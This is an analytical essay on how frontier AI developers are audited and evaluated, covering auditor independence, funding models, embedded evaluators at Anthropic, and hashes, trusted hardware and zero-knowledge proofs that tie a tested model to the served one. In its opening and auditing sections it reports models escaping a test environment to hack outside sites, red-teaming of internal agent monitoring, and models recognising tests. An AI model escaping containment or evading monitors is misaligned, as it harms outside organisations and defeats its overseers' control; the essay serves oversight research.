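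Models caused real harm during testing in the summer of 2026, which raises the question of whether earlier tests should have revealed the risk. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Pauses Some Development of Astra Model on Security Concerns* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. Days later, Claude models, including Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5, reached the internet from another test environment and hacked outside organisations. SecureBio had tested GPT-5.6 Sol, but for biological risk, so it can't be blamed for failing to predict a break-in. Customers who read only that a model was "independently tested" may easily assume that the testing was much broader.

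Rejected advice is also hard to trace. OpenAI's record of the gpt-oss recommendations is an exception, and a rejection there may have been reasonable. More often, an outsider's report lists recommendations and the public never learns which ones the developer followed. METR, for example, has advised Anthropic to investigate test awareness in more depth and to improve its staff surveys. A short public reply to each recommendation would take a developer very little effort.

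### How much credit outside testing deserves

The published cases probably went better than the typical one. A developer benefits from publicising a fault that outsiders found and its engineers quickly fixed, but has much less reason to publicise one it couldn't fix. Brundage and colleagues observe that developers can influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use non-public information. The contract excerpts that OpenAI released in 2025 treat the outputs of unreleased models as confidential, so a tester would need permission to report that an early variant rarely refused dangerous requests. OpenAI evidently allowed SecureBio to report this about GPT-6.2 Astra, but the public can't know how often developers have refused permission.

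It is also unclear what the developers would have found on their own. OpenAI noticed in its own tests that the GPT-6.2 models had become easier to jailbreak, and it adjusted their refusals. It might also have found the weakness that SecureBio reported, especially since earlier models had refused all such requests. OpenAI says its biological safeguards went through more than 5,000 hours of other testing in 2025, some of it by other outside partners. It cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra on the basis of internal tests alone.

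The evidence that outsiders made a difference is better when they found a fault after the developer had finished its own work. OpenAI had already released ChatGPT Agent when CAISI found flaws in it, so OpenAI's own testing had evidently failed to remove them. Anthropic had likewise finished its risk report when METR noticed the miscounted survey answer. When outsiders test a model before release, the developer is still looking for faults too, and can always say it would have found the same ones before launch.

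No controlled comparison has measured whether outside testing reduces the number of serious faults that appear in use. Researchers would need similar models, some tested by outsiders and some not, but there are too few frontier models and they differ in too many ways. The companies that invite the most testing may also be the most careful in other respects, so a simple comparison between companies could overstate the effect of outside testing.

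Smaller experiments are still possible. Before outsiders begin testing, a developer could give a sealed list of the faults it already knows about to someone both sides trust. Any confirmed fault missing from the list would be new to the developer. A developer could also plant several faults in a test version of a model and count how many the outsiders find in a week and in a month. The result would apply only to faults like the planted ones, but it would be a first measurement of how much longer access helps outsiders find faults.

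## Auditing the company, and keeping the auditor independent

Somebody has to audit the company to find out how its staff use a model before release, how well it guards the weights, and whether its executives keep their safety promises, because planting faults in a model would show only how well outsiders test models. The auditor will see much that the public never can, so the public has to trust the auditor. That is hard if the auditor relies on the company for money or future business.

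Brundage and colleagues want auditors to verify a developer's claims about safety and security, and to judge its practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice. Their audits would cover misuse, unintended model behaviour, information security, and social harms such as addiction to AI. The same audit would therefore examine emotional dependence, for which OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has no thresholds, alongside biological weapons.

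### What an auditor checks besides the model

Even a model that refuses every hacking request is dangerous if a thief can copy its weights from a badly protected server. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for drawing a conclusion about a whole company from a test of one component. They want auditors to examine a company's computing hardware and how it makes decisions, as well as its models.

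Auditors would check how a company uses its models internally, since a model can do damage there before any customer has access to it. METR's *Updates* list two such outside checks in 2026. In March, METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks trying to get past part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security. In October, it reported on a three-week test of OpenAI's monitoring, which it carried out with a member of Redwood Research. The testers found new vulnerabilities both times. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) reports that when the OpenAI test began, the company was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by trial and error. Nobody could have found that gap by testing the released model. OpenAI now monitors all reinforcement learning runs for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

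An auditor checking security would ask who can copy the weights and how quickly the company would notice a theft. Auditors also need good security, because they hold companies' secrets. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they got nothing sensitive.

Decision records are the minutes, drafts and messages that precede a launch. An auditor could use them to settle questions that outsiders can only speculate about, such as whether OpenAI had seen UK AISI's hacking results when it wrote the GPT-6 Astra system card. The auditor could also compare a company's safety commitments with what it did. For example, if a company promised to run certain tests before its staff used a new model, the auditor could check the dates.

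Documents leave things out, so auditors also need to interview staff, who must feel free to talk. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three employees for breaking its rules on handling sensitive information, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Two of them said they believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Whoever is right, other employees may now hesitate to speak to an auditor, so a company that wants a credible audit should tell its staff in writing what they may discuss.

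### What METR learned about Anthropic's pace

METR's study of how fast Anthropic is improving its models shows what an outsider can learn inside a company. METR worked on it from 12 August to 29 October 2026, using training data, results from unreleased models and interviews with staff, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. A faster pace matters for safety because it leaves a company less time to find and fix the faults in each model.

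In a system card, Anthropic had already reported a speed-up of 1.7 times. METR's estimate is higher because it included models that Anthropic hadn't released. METR could also compare the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report because it had read both, and it concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration", as KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports.

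The public can't check METR's reasoning, however. Anthropic had the right to redact confidential information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that this makes METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details are commercially sensitive and would show other companies how to go faster. Both reasons are plausible, but only the second is about safety, and readers can't tell which one explains a particular redaction. A second independent reviewer could read the redacted passages and report how many were redacted for safety.

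### Four levels of assurance

Some audits justify much more confidence than others. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels, from AAL-1, a time-limited audit of a particular system, to AAL-4, continuous verification that would work even if the company were trying to deceive the auditor. For example, suppose a developer states that none of its staff used a new model until the safety tests were complete.

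- AAL-1: The auditor tests the system for a limited time and sees some confidential information, but relies heavily on what the company provides. It would probably ask the developer about internal use and have to accept the answer. Such an audit can expose a false claim about how the system behaves, but it can't rule out bad practices elsewhere in the company.
- AAL-2: The auditor sees more confidential information, relies less on the company's word and considers risks across the whole organisation. It could read the launch records and interview engineers separately, which would probably reveal an honest mistake or an exaggeration. A group of employees who had agreed on a false story might still get away with it.
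- AAL-3: The auditor takes still less for granted. It might compare the launch records with the company's computing logs, so anyone who wanted to deceive it would have to falsify several kinds of evidence consistently.
- AAL-4: The auditor can rule out any deception large enough to matter. It would need evidence that the company could not have forged, such as tamper-resistant records from the chips themselves.

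In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues described AAL-1 as the peak of current practice. They recommended it as a starting point for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They judged AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet technically or organisationally feasible, and called for research and pilot audits to change that.

METR's study of Anthropic looks closer to AAL-2 than to AAL-1, since METR interviewed staff, used a good deal of internal data and examined the company rather than one model. The study took 11 weeks to answer a few questions about the pace of development, which suggests that a full audit would take much longer. METR worked from data that Anthropic supplied, so it could not have ruled out deception.

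AAL-2 would probably be enough to answer most questions about system cards, such as whether a company left out its worse results. The higher levels matter more when the auditor has reason to expect lies, for example if rival countries agreed to limit AI development and each suspected the other of cheating.

The paper proposes that each finding list its assumptions and lapse automatically when one of them stops being true. For example, if an auditor approves a model's safeguards and the developer then replaces a filter, customers should no longer be able to cite the approval. The paper would also let companies correct factual errors in a draft but not influence its conclusions. The board, and in some cases a regulator, would receive the full report, while the public might see a summary or a redacted version.

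### Evaluators inside Anthropic

Embedded evaluators work inside an AI company with access comparable to an employee's. This gives them more time to learn about its systems than an auditor who arrives a few days before a launch. On 18 September, Anthropic announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that the consulting firm Accenture would provide such evaluators. Six days earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had promised in an essay to embed evaluators. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work, which includes red teaming, testing safeguards and assessing whether models behave as intended. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build up this kind of evaluation.

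Anthropic argues that embedded evaluators can watch a model develop during training, follow the decisions about it and talk to the people who make them. They could then verify that the company keeps its commitments, notice risks it has overlooked and report incidents. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds that outsiders can examine what is too dangerous or commercially sensitive to publish, which is much the same argument that Brundage and colleagues make for audits. It is a good argument as long as the evaluators can publish their conclusions.

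Anthropic admitted in September that no standards existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. The following month, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open. Days later, Anthropic announced three tiers of access, which NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes.

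| Tier | Access | Right to publish | Evaluator named |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Narrow investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio |
| 2 | More information | Without approval, but Anthropic can redact | None |
| 3 | Similar to an employee's | Similar to tier 2 | METR |

Six METR employees now have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can publicly question those redactions without revealing what they conceal.

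These are much better terms than most outside testers get, but so far they apply only to METR. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, needs permission to publish, though Anthropic says it may expand SecureBio's rights afterwards. It is less clear how much access Accenture has. In September, Anthropic described embedded evaluation as employee-like, but in October it said that its partnerships other than METR's were at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights. A customer who read only the September announcement could overestimate how much Accenture was already checking.

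Working inside a company can also make an evaluator less willing to criticise it. Boeing's 737 MAX is the best-known example. Two of these aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after automatic flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed their noses down. The US aviation regulator had delegated part of its certification work to Boeing employees, who were supposed to represent the regulator. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found in its 2020 report on the aircraft that some of these employees knew a test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to the software in a simulator. Boeing considered such a delay potentially catastrophic, but the committee found no evidence that anyone had told the regulator. Evaluators working inside AI companies therefore need an outside employer and a direct way to report to it. METR's staff have both,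 since METR pays them and publishes its own reports.

### Accenture's other business with Anthropic

Accenture's evaluators also work for an outside company, but that company earns money from Anthropic's products. Anthropic (2025) announced a business group with Accenture to help companies adopt Claude, and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on it. In March 2026 Accenture launched a security product that runs on Claude, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic To Embed Accenture Evaluators To Test AI Safety*. Accenture has also forecast that its work with AI partners such as Anthropic and OpenAI would more than double in a year. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, notes that Accenture is the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. NPR found that neither company addressed the potential conflict of interest in its press release.

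Nobody has shown that this business has influenced an evaluation, and Accenture has barely begun evaluating. Its evaluators could be too lenient without falsifying anything, by spending their time on safeguards they expected to work or by describing a serious fault in mild language. If they reported that Claude was unsafe for companies to use, colleagues who had just persuaded clients to use it would have to explain the finding to those clients.

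There are still reasons to choose Accenture. Anthropic values its knowledge of how businesses use AI, which a small research group would lack. Accenture is also large enough to survive losing Anthropic as a client, while a small evaluator might not be. The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation* reports that the agreement isn't exclusive, so Accenture can evaluate other developers and Anthropic can bring in other evaluators. But Accenture could provide the same knowledge by advising an evaluator that doesn't sell Claude.

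On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, among them Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, published an open letter on embedded evaluators. They wanted the evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, they set three minimum terms:

- Frontier AI companies should not own or govern the evaluator.
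- The evaluator should have no other significant commercial business with those companies.
- The evaluator should accept no payment or other reward that depends on its findings.

Accenture seems to fail the test on commercial business, unless training 30,000 staff on Claude doesn't count as significant. The researchers' minimum terms don't forbid a developer from paying its evaluator, so Anthropic's direct funding passes if the fee doesn't depend on what Accenture finds. Even with a fixed fee, a developer could reward leniency by renewing the contract. A long contract that the developer couldn't end early because it disliked a report would protect evaluators better.

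Auditors can lose their independence when they also do other business with the companies they audit. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and about $27 million for consulting and other work. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) argue that Andersen ignored signs of fraud to avoid upsetting a valuable client. Enron collapsed in 2001, and many of its employees lost their jobs and pensions. In 2002 the US Congress banned auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. AI developers could adopt a similar rule without waiting for a law, by not hiring evaluators that also sell or promote the developers' products.

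### METR's ties to the companies it reviews

METR has no product to sell and takes no money from AI companies. It depends on donations and can't accept any made by frontier AI companies' employees or at their direction, according to its page on funding and conflicts of interest. It does accept significant free use of the companies' models. A small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office, and UK AISI is among its funders.

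NPR reports that METR has also disclosed less formal ties. It works from a research centre that also hosts some AI company staff, and some people on one of its projects had close personal relationships with such staff. METR acknowledged that its free access and its work with unreleased models give it an incentive to stay on good terms with the companies. David Sacks and other critics have questioned its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

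This criticism is partly fair. METR needs access to unreleased models to do much of its work, and a developer could withdraw that access after a harsh report. Friendships may also matter, since it is unpleasant to accuse a friend's team of carelessness. But METR has repeatedly criticised Anthropic in public, most recently over the understated risk report. METR's critics would have a stronger argument if they could point to a finding that it had softened, though this is hard for outsiders because they don't see the drafts.

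METR would struggle to avoid all such ties. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, a non-profit that promotes independent verification of AI companies, told NPR that there are only a few dozen evaluation organisations in the world. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, said that people with enough expertise will probably have had contact with the companies. A rule that barred everyone with a friend or former colleague at a developer would leave few people able to do the job. A narrower rule could bar people from reviewing the work of close friends or holding shares in a company they assess. Brundage and colleagues also propose a waiting period for anyone who moves between a developer and an auditor, in either direction.

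### An experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on auditors' incentives comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, which requires factories likely to pollute heavily to have an annual environmental audit. Each factory used to choose and pay its own auditor. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different system, and published the results as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

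Their experiment covered 473 plants over two years. About half, chosen at random, continued under the old rules. For the others, the researchers made three main changes. They assigned an auditor to each plant at random, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool, and sent other technicians to repeat some of the auditors' measurements soon afterward. The auditors knew about these back-checks. In the second year, their pay depended partly on their accuracy.

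Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter (soot and dust), when the true figure was 59%. Many of their readings were just below the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Auditors who worked under both systems were more truthful under the new rules, so the improvement didn't come simply from finding more honest people.

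The plants' average emissions also fell by a modest 0.21 standard deviations, and the heaviest polluters made most of the reductions. Few studies of auditing measure whether the thing being audited got better. But the researchers changed several rules at once, so the experiment can't show how much each change contributed.

### Applying Gujarat's rules to AI companies

Central payment would be the easiest measure for AI companies to copy, because it works just as well with five clients as with 500. Someone other than the developer would collect the money and pay the evaluator a fee set in advance.

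Random assignment is harder with so few evaluators. A biology specialist can't audit a company's computer security, so the draw would have to be among organisations qualified for each part of the audit, and there might be only two or three. Even a draw between two would prevent a developer from choosing the more lenient one. But a draw can't fix evaluators' dependence on a small number of developers. An auditor in Gujarat who annoyed one plant owner had hundreds of other possible clients, while an AI evaluator who annoys Anthropic may be annoying a fifth of the market and several possible future employers.

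The opposite danger is that a few auditors become too powerful. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has welcomed embedded evaluators but warned against letting a handful of entities control oversight. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that an evaluator working with only one AI company should move on after a set period, much as British rules require for the auditors of listed companies. But evaluators who moved too often would lose what they had learned. During its 11 weeks at Anthropic, METR changed its mind several times about what might slow the company down, and a team that started again every year might never reach a settled view. The outgoing and incoming evaluators could overlap for a few months.

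Back-checks would work well for test scores. A second evaluator could rerun a random tenth of the tests on the same checkpoint, without the first evaluator knowing which tenth. Back-checks would work less well for judgements about a company's decisions, because two careful reviewers might read the same minutes and disagree about whether the executives took a warning seriously. A second reviewer could still check that the minutes contained what the first had reported. Paying evaluators for accuracy would be a mistake when they assess rare disasters, because if an evaluator puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1% and none occurs, nobody can tell whether the estimate was right.

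Plants in Gujarat also had a reason to take an honest audit seriously, because the regulator could order them to close. Most AI developers currently risk only bad publicity. Illinois will require large frontier developers to have independent audits from 2028, but that is much weaker than requiring them to fix the problems an audit finds. If a critical report has no consequences, honest audits will inform the public but won't make the models much safer.

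### Who should pay

Whoever pays the evaluators may influence what they examine, even without interfering with their findings. Each of the four main funding sources has a different weakness.

| Source of money | Main advantage | Main weakness | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Large sums are available now | It can reward leniency with more work | Anthropic paying Accenture |
| A pooled fund | No single developer chooses or pays the evaluator | Companies could influence the fund together | The proposed AI Assessment Fund |
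| Government | Evaluators don't need the industry's money | Politicians can cut budgets or steer the work | UK AISI |
| Philanthropy | Developers have no financial hold | Donations are unpredictable, and donors have their own views | METR |

Anthropic says it is funding Accenture directly for now because developers can pay immediately and on a large scale. It agrees with its critics that the money should eventually come from a pooled fund or from governments. That makes the arrangement easier to defend as a temporary measure, but Anthropic has given no date for ending it.

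Philanthropy has supported much of the independent work so far, and donors can provide large sums. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months of 2026, but Anthropic and Accenture each expect to spend much more, an average of $200 million a year. Koivula and Tlaie consider philanthropy too unpredictable to support the whole field. Donors who worry about catastrophic AI risks may also prefer to pay for tests of those risks, which would leave less money for work on bias or teenagers' emotional dependence on chatbots.

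A government can pay for such neglected work and has no product to sell. But officials who want their country's companies to beat foreign competitors may not welcome bad news about them, and a new administration can change an institute's priorities or close it. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free from both commercial and political influence, which counts against relying on the state alone.

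A pooled fund comes closest to the system that worked in Gujarat. Koivula and Tlaie propose that each leading company contribute about 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, and that the fund choose and pay the evaluators. They estimated in 2025 that this would raise $10 million to $50 million from each company. An independent non-profit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society, and evaluators would have a protected way to report interference.

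Because the formula is based on capital spending, a developer that rents its computing power might pay almost nothing while the owner of the data centre paid a lot. A charge based on the computing power used to train and run models would be fairer. The proposed amounts may also be too low for embedded evaluation, judging by what Anthropic and Accenture plan to spend. Koivula and Tlaie would let the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, bring the first members together and provide the first money. Developers should then have no vote on which evaluator the fund appoints or dismisses, because otherwise they would still be choosing their own auditors, only collectively.

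An evaluator isn't fully independent if the developer can shut it out, no matter who funds it. METR already works without the companies' money but still needs their models and data. Evaluators therefore need guaranteed access for a fixed period. Before any fund exists, Anthropic could give several years of evaluation money to a non-profit it doesn't control, let that body choose the evaluators, and promise them the same access whatever they publish.

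## Proving that the tested model is the released model

Even an evaluator with secure funding and guaranteed access tests only one checkpoint with one set of safeguards. Customers may get something different, as they did when METR tested an early version of the model behind Fable 5.2. Developers can also change a product after launch without changing its name. As Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) points out, an outside evaluator cannot confirm that the model it tested is the one customers are using.

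### What can differ

A chatbot's replies depend on much more than its weights. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, lists many of the changes a provider could make without customers noticing. The main differences between a tested model and a product are:

- The weights. The developer may release a later checkpoint, or serve a smaller model under the same name.
- The precision. Providers often store the weights as less precise numbers to save money, which engineers call quantisation.
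- The standing instructions and the reasoning budget. A model may behave differently if it has new instructions or less time to think.
- The filters. Testers often work with them off.
- The tools. A model that can only chat during a test may be able to run programs in the product.
- The routing. Fable 5.1 openly passes flagged requests to Claude Opus 4.8, and a provider could also quietly send some requests to a cheaper model at busy times.

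Most such changes have innocent reasons. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) describes a dishonest change, the "Volkswagen scenario", named after the carmaker whose diesel cars ran cleaner in official tests than on the road. In this scenario, a company gives a model safety training that lowers its performance, publishes the safety scores, and then serves the version without that training.

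### Detecting a switch from the replies

Customers can check whether a model has been swapped for another by comparing replies. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) describes a way to test companies that resell access to other companies' models. An auditor makes a statistical fingerprint of the claimed model from a reference source, then checks whether the reseller's replies match it.

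*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) reports that a test of this kind, using only the text of the replies, flagged a different base model 78% of the time. It flagged a small change in temperature 8% of the time; temperature is the setting for how randomly a model picks its words. Repeating the test catches more switches but also causes more false alarms. If three runs were independent, all three would miss a swapped model about 1% of the time, but at least one would flag a provider that had only adjusted the temperature 22% of the time.

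The test also flagged 61% of cases in which the same model switched between minimum and high reasoning effort. The paper counts the switch as an honest adjustment, but a safety evaluator would want to know about it.

Such tests work best against crude cheating. According to Song, nobody can detect a switch from the text alone if it affects only a small share of requests. A provider might also recognise the test questions and send only those to the right model. Log-probabilities would make the comparison more precise, but many providers don't offer them. The auditor also needs a trustworthy original to compare with. A reseller's customer can get one from the developer, but that doesn't help if the developer made the switch. Evaluators could record a fingerprint during pre-release testing and compare it with the released product's, which would take very little effort.

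### Hashes of the weights and the questions

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. Changing one bit of the file produces a completely different string, and nobody can feasibly find two files with the same string. A developer can publish a hash of its weights before a test at almost no cost, and anyone who later has the weights can hash them to check that they are the same file.

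Anyone can check the hash of a model with public weights, but only people with access to the file, such as an embedded evaluator, can check the hash of a closed model. The hash also can't show which file the developer loaded during the test or uses to serve customers today. It covers the standing instructions and filters only if the developer hashes those too. Someone could guess a short set of instructions and confirm the guess by hashing it, so the developer should add a long secret random number to the instructions before hashing them. Cryptographers call the result a commitment, because the developer can reveal the contents later but can't change them.

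An evaluator can also publish a hash of its questions and grading rules before the test. If it publishes the questions afterwards, anyone can confirm that it didn't drop the ones the model failed, but they must still trust that nobody leaked the questions to the developer. Because an evaluator could publish hashes for ten sets of questions and reveal only the set with the most flattering results, it should have to list every hash in a public register.

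Evaluators can never publish some questions, such as those about making viruses, but they could show them to a second reviewer, who would confirm that they match the hash. For less dangerous tests, evaluators can structure the commitment so that they can reveal a few questions without revealing the rest. *Who Verifies the Benchmark?* (2026) proposes recording such commitments on a blockchain and keeping graders blind until the scores are fixed. In its pilot study, AI graders changed some of their scores once the blinding ended.

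### A signed report from trusted hardware

Some processors can run a program in an encrypted area of memory that the machine's operator can't read or alter. The processor measures the software it has loaded and signs the measurement with a secret key. Anyone can then check the signature against the manufacturer's public key, a process called attestation.

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype that runs safety tests in a sealed area of the hardware. The developer sends in its encrypted model, and the auditor sends in its encrypted questions and test program. Neither side sees what the other sent. The hardware runs the test and signs a report containing the score and the hashes of the model, questions and program. Later, a customer can send prompts to a model in another sealed area, which won't start if the model's hash differs from the one in the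 report.

The prototype ran Llama 3.1, a small model with public weights, on ordinary processors because the chosen hardware couldn't use graphics chips (GPUs). This cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $0.12 on a GPU, and produced fewer than two tokens per second. The overhead has since fallen a great deal. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports an overhead of under 7% for an 8-billion-parameter model on Nvidia's trusted hardware, and almost none for a 70-billion-parameter one. In 2025, Schnabl and colleagues could not have split a model across several protected GPUs. Nvidia's Blackwell systems now also encrypt the links between GPUs, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), so model size is much less of an obstacle.

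To save memory, Schnabl and colleagues tested a compressed version of Llama. It scored 51.4% on a general knowledge test, while the full-precision version scored 58.9% on a GPU that also allowed longer inputs. Their design lets a developer prove that it made the compressed model from the full one, then audit the compressed model and release the full one. The tested and released models would then differ again, and proving that one was made from the other doesn't prove that they behave the same way. Developers should use the cheaper hardware to test the full model.

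People who rely on a signed report have to trust the chip's manufacturer. According to *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a guide to AMD's technology, this includes trusting that the silicon has no backdoors, the root keys are secure and the firmware has no exploitable flaws. Attestation shows only which code the machine loaded, so someone also has to read the test program. *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes attacks by people with physical access to the machine, which is a good reason not to run the test in the developer's own building. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating an audit on several manufacturers' hardware so that people can choose which to trust, but one compromised chip could leak the model and the questions.

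Some companies already sell attested services. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) reports that Microsoft's Azure has one whose public policy specifies the approved model, software and standing instructions. Tinfoil (2026), which runs models in sealed hardware, says its customers can check on each request that it is using the weights it committed to. Anthropic has published only an early sketch of how it might serve models this way.

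### A zero-knowledge proof of the score

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer show that a model with a particular commitment produced a particular reply, without revealing the weights. Anyone can check the proof on an ordinary computer without having to trust a chip manufacturer.

The developer first writes the model's calculations as equations between whole numbers, and must then prove that it knows values that satisfy all of them. Much of the work consists of enormous sums, because multiplying matrices means multiplying pairs of numbers and adding the results. In *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) explain a common shortcut called sumcheck. In each round, the checker issues a random challenge, and the developer's answer halves the size of the problem. A sum of 2ⁿ terms takes n rounds, so a billion terms take only about 30. A false total will almost certainly fail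 the check.

South and colleagues showed in 2024 that such proofs could cover a whole evaluation with only the score made public, but the method was extremely slow. The newer systems in the table prove individual replies, though a developer could combine many of these proofs into one for a score. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured zkLLM, a system from 2024. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) presents a system for models with public weights. FlashProve, which Anthropic released in November 2026 with partners including MIT and the Swiss university EPFL, works on a much larger model.

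| System | Parameters in the model | Time to prove | Size of proof | Time to check | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues | 250,000 | 46 minutes for one token | 0.7 MB | 3 seconds | Yes |
| zkLLM | 7 billion | 6.5 minutes for one pass | 0.2 MB | 2 seconds | Yes |
| Sable | 32 billion | 93 seconds for 4,096 tokens | 141 MB | 19 seconds | No |
| FlashProve | 400 billion | About 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens, averaged over a batch | 19 MB | 17 seconds | Yes |

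The systems ran on different hardware and proved slightly different things, but the progress is substantial. At FlashProve's speed, one GPU could prove 1,000 test replies of 1,024 tokens each, including the prompt, in under three hours. Proving every customer's reply would still be far too expensive, because FlashProve uses about 72 times as much GPU time as ordinary software does to process the same text.

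Customers could demand proofs for random replies instead. If a provider secretly used a cheaper model for 5% of requests, checking 100 random replies would have a 99.4% chance of catching it.

A serious obstacle to using these proofs for today's products is that they need exact whole-number arithmetic, while AI services normally use floating-point arithmetic. The proofs therefore cover a slightly different version of the model from the one in use. Floating-point rounding can vary with the hardware and the number of requests processed at once, and a tiny difference can change one word and so everything after it. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 ordinary replies matched the top choices of FlashProve's whole-number model at every position, which means an honest provider would fail a check that required a complete match.

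Converting a model to whole-number arithmetic may change its test scores less than its wording. On two models, Solberg's whole-number versions scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals in tests of general knowledge and mathematics. It is less clear whether refusals would change as little. A developer could avoid the question by serving customers the whole-number version. Song tries to prove the original arithmetic by checking random parts of it, but under the default settings a provider could skip almost half of the computation and still pass.

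FlashProve also handles only 1,024 tokens at a time and doesn't cover random sampling, as Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports. It could prove which model answered a short question, but not which model took a hacking test that runs to millions of tokens. For now, trusted hardware is more practical for most safety tests.

### Checking one score

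Suppose an evaluator has 1,000 secret questions about making dangerous viruses. A developer wants to show that its finished product refuses 97% of them. With trusted hardware, they could proceed as follows:

1. The developer publishes a commitment to everything it plans to release, including the weights, standing instructions, filters and settings.
2. The evaluator then chooses its questions and publishes a commitment to them and to the grading rules. The test program is public.
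3. Both send their encrypted files to a machine run by a cloud company that has no stake in the result. The machine checks the files against the commitments.
4. The machine runs the test and publishes a signed report with the commitments, the hash of the test program and the score, 970 refusals out of 1,000.
5. A member of the public uses free software to check the signature and the dates, and to confirm that the commitments match.
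6. After launch, the customer's app asks the server for a signed statement that it is running the same configuration.

The developer must commit to a model before seeing the test questions, so that it can't train the model on them. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a proof system for checking trained models, the auditor also chooses the test inputs after the developer commits.

To construct a zero-knowledge proof, the developer would need to see the test questions as well as have the weights. The public still wouldn't see the questions, but the evaluator would need new ones for every release. Trusted hardware protects the questions better, though it requires trust in a manufacturer.

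The developer might also test five versions and publish only the best score. To prevent this, the machine should record each test in a public register when the test starts, and add the result when it finishes.

The member of the public has now confirmed the score without seeing the weights or the questions, but still doesn't know whether the questions were good. The questions might be so blunt that any model would refuse them, or the model might have recognised that it was being tested. South and colleagues acknowledge that a company could train a model to do well on a benchmark, serve exactly that model and pass every check. The public could learn more about the questions' quality from a second biologist who read them in confidence than from any cryptographic proof.

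### When a result should expire

Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to lapse when their assumptions stop being true. Published commitments would make many of these lapses visible, because any change to the product would produce a new hash. But correcting a spelling mistake in the instructions also produces a new hash, and it would be absurd to repeat months of testing for that. Developers could publish a separate commitment for each component, so that outsiders could see what kind of change had occurred. A reasonable set of rules would be:

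| Change | Results that should lapse |
|---|---|
| New or retrained weights | All of them |
| Lower precision | All of them, unless a repeat of a random sample gives the same scores |
| New standing instructions | Ethics and refusal tests, unless the change is trivial |
| A new or altered filter | Jailbreak tests of the finished product |
| New tools or a larger token budget | Tests of dangerous capabilities and of agents |
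| Routing to another model | Any result that the other model hasn't matched on the same test |

An independent evaluator should decide whether a change to the model is trivial, because the developer would save time and money by calling it trivial. Many of the repeat tests could be automated. If the evaluator's questions are already in a sealed machine, rerunning them on a new version might take only hours. Tests that depend on human experts will take longer, and a developer that often changes its model's weights should expect to pay for these tests repeatedly.

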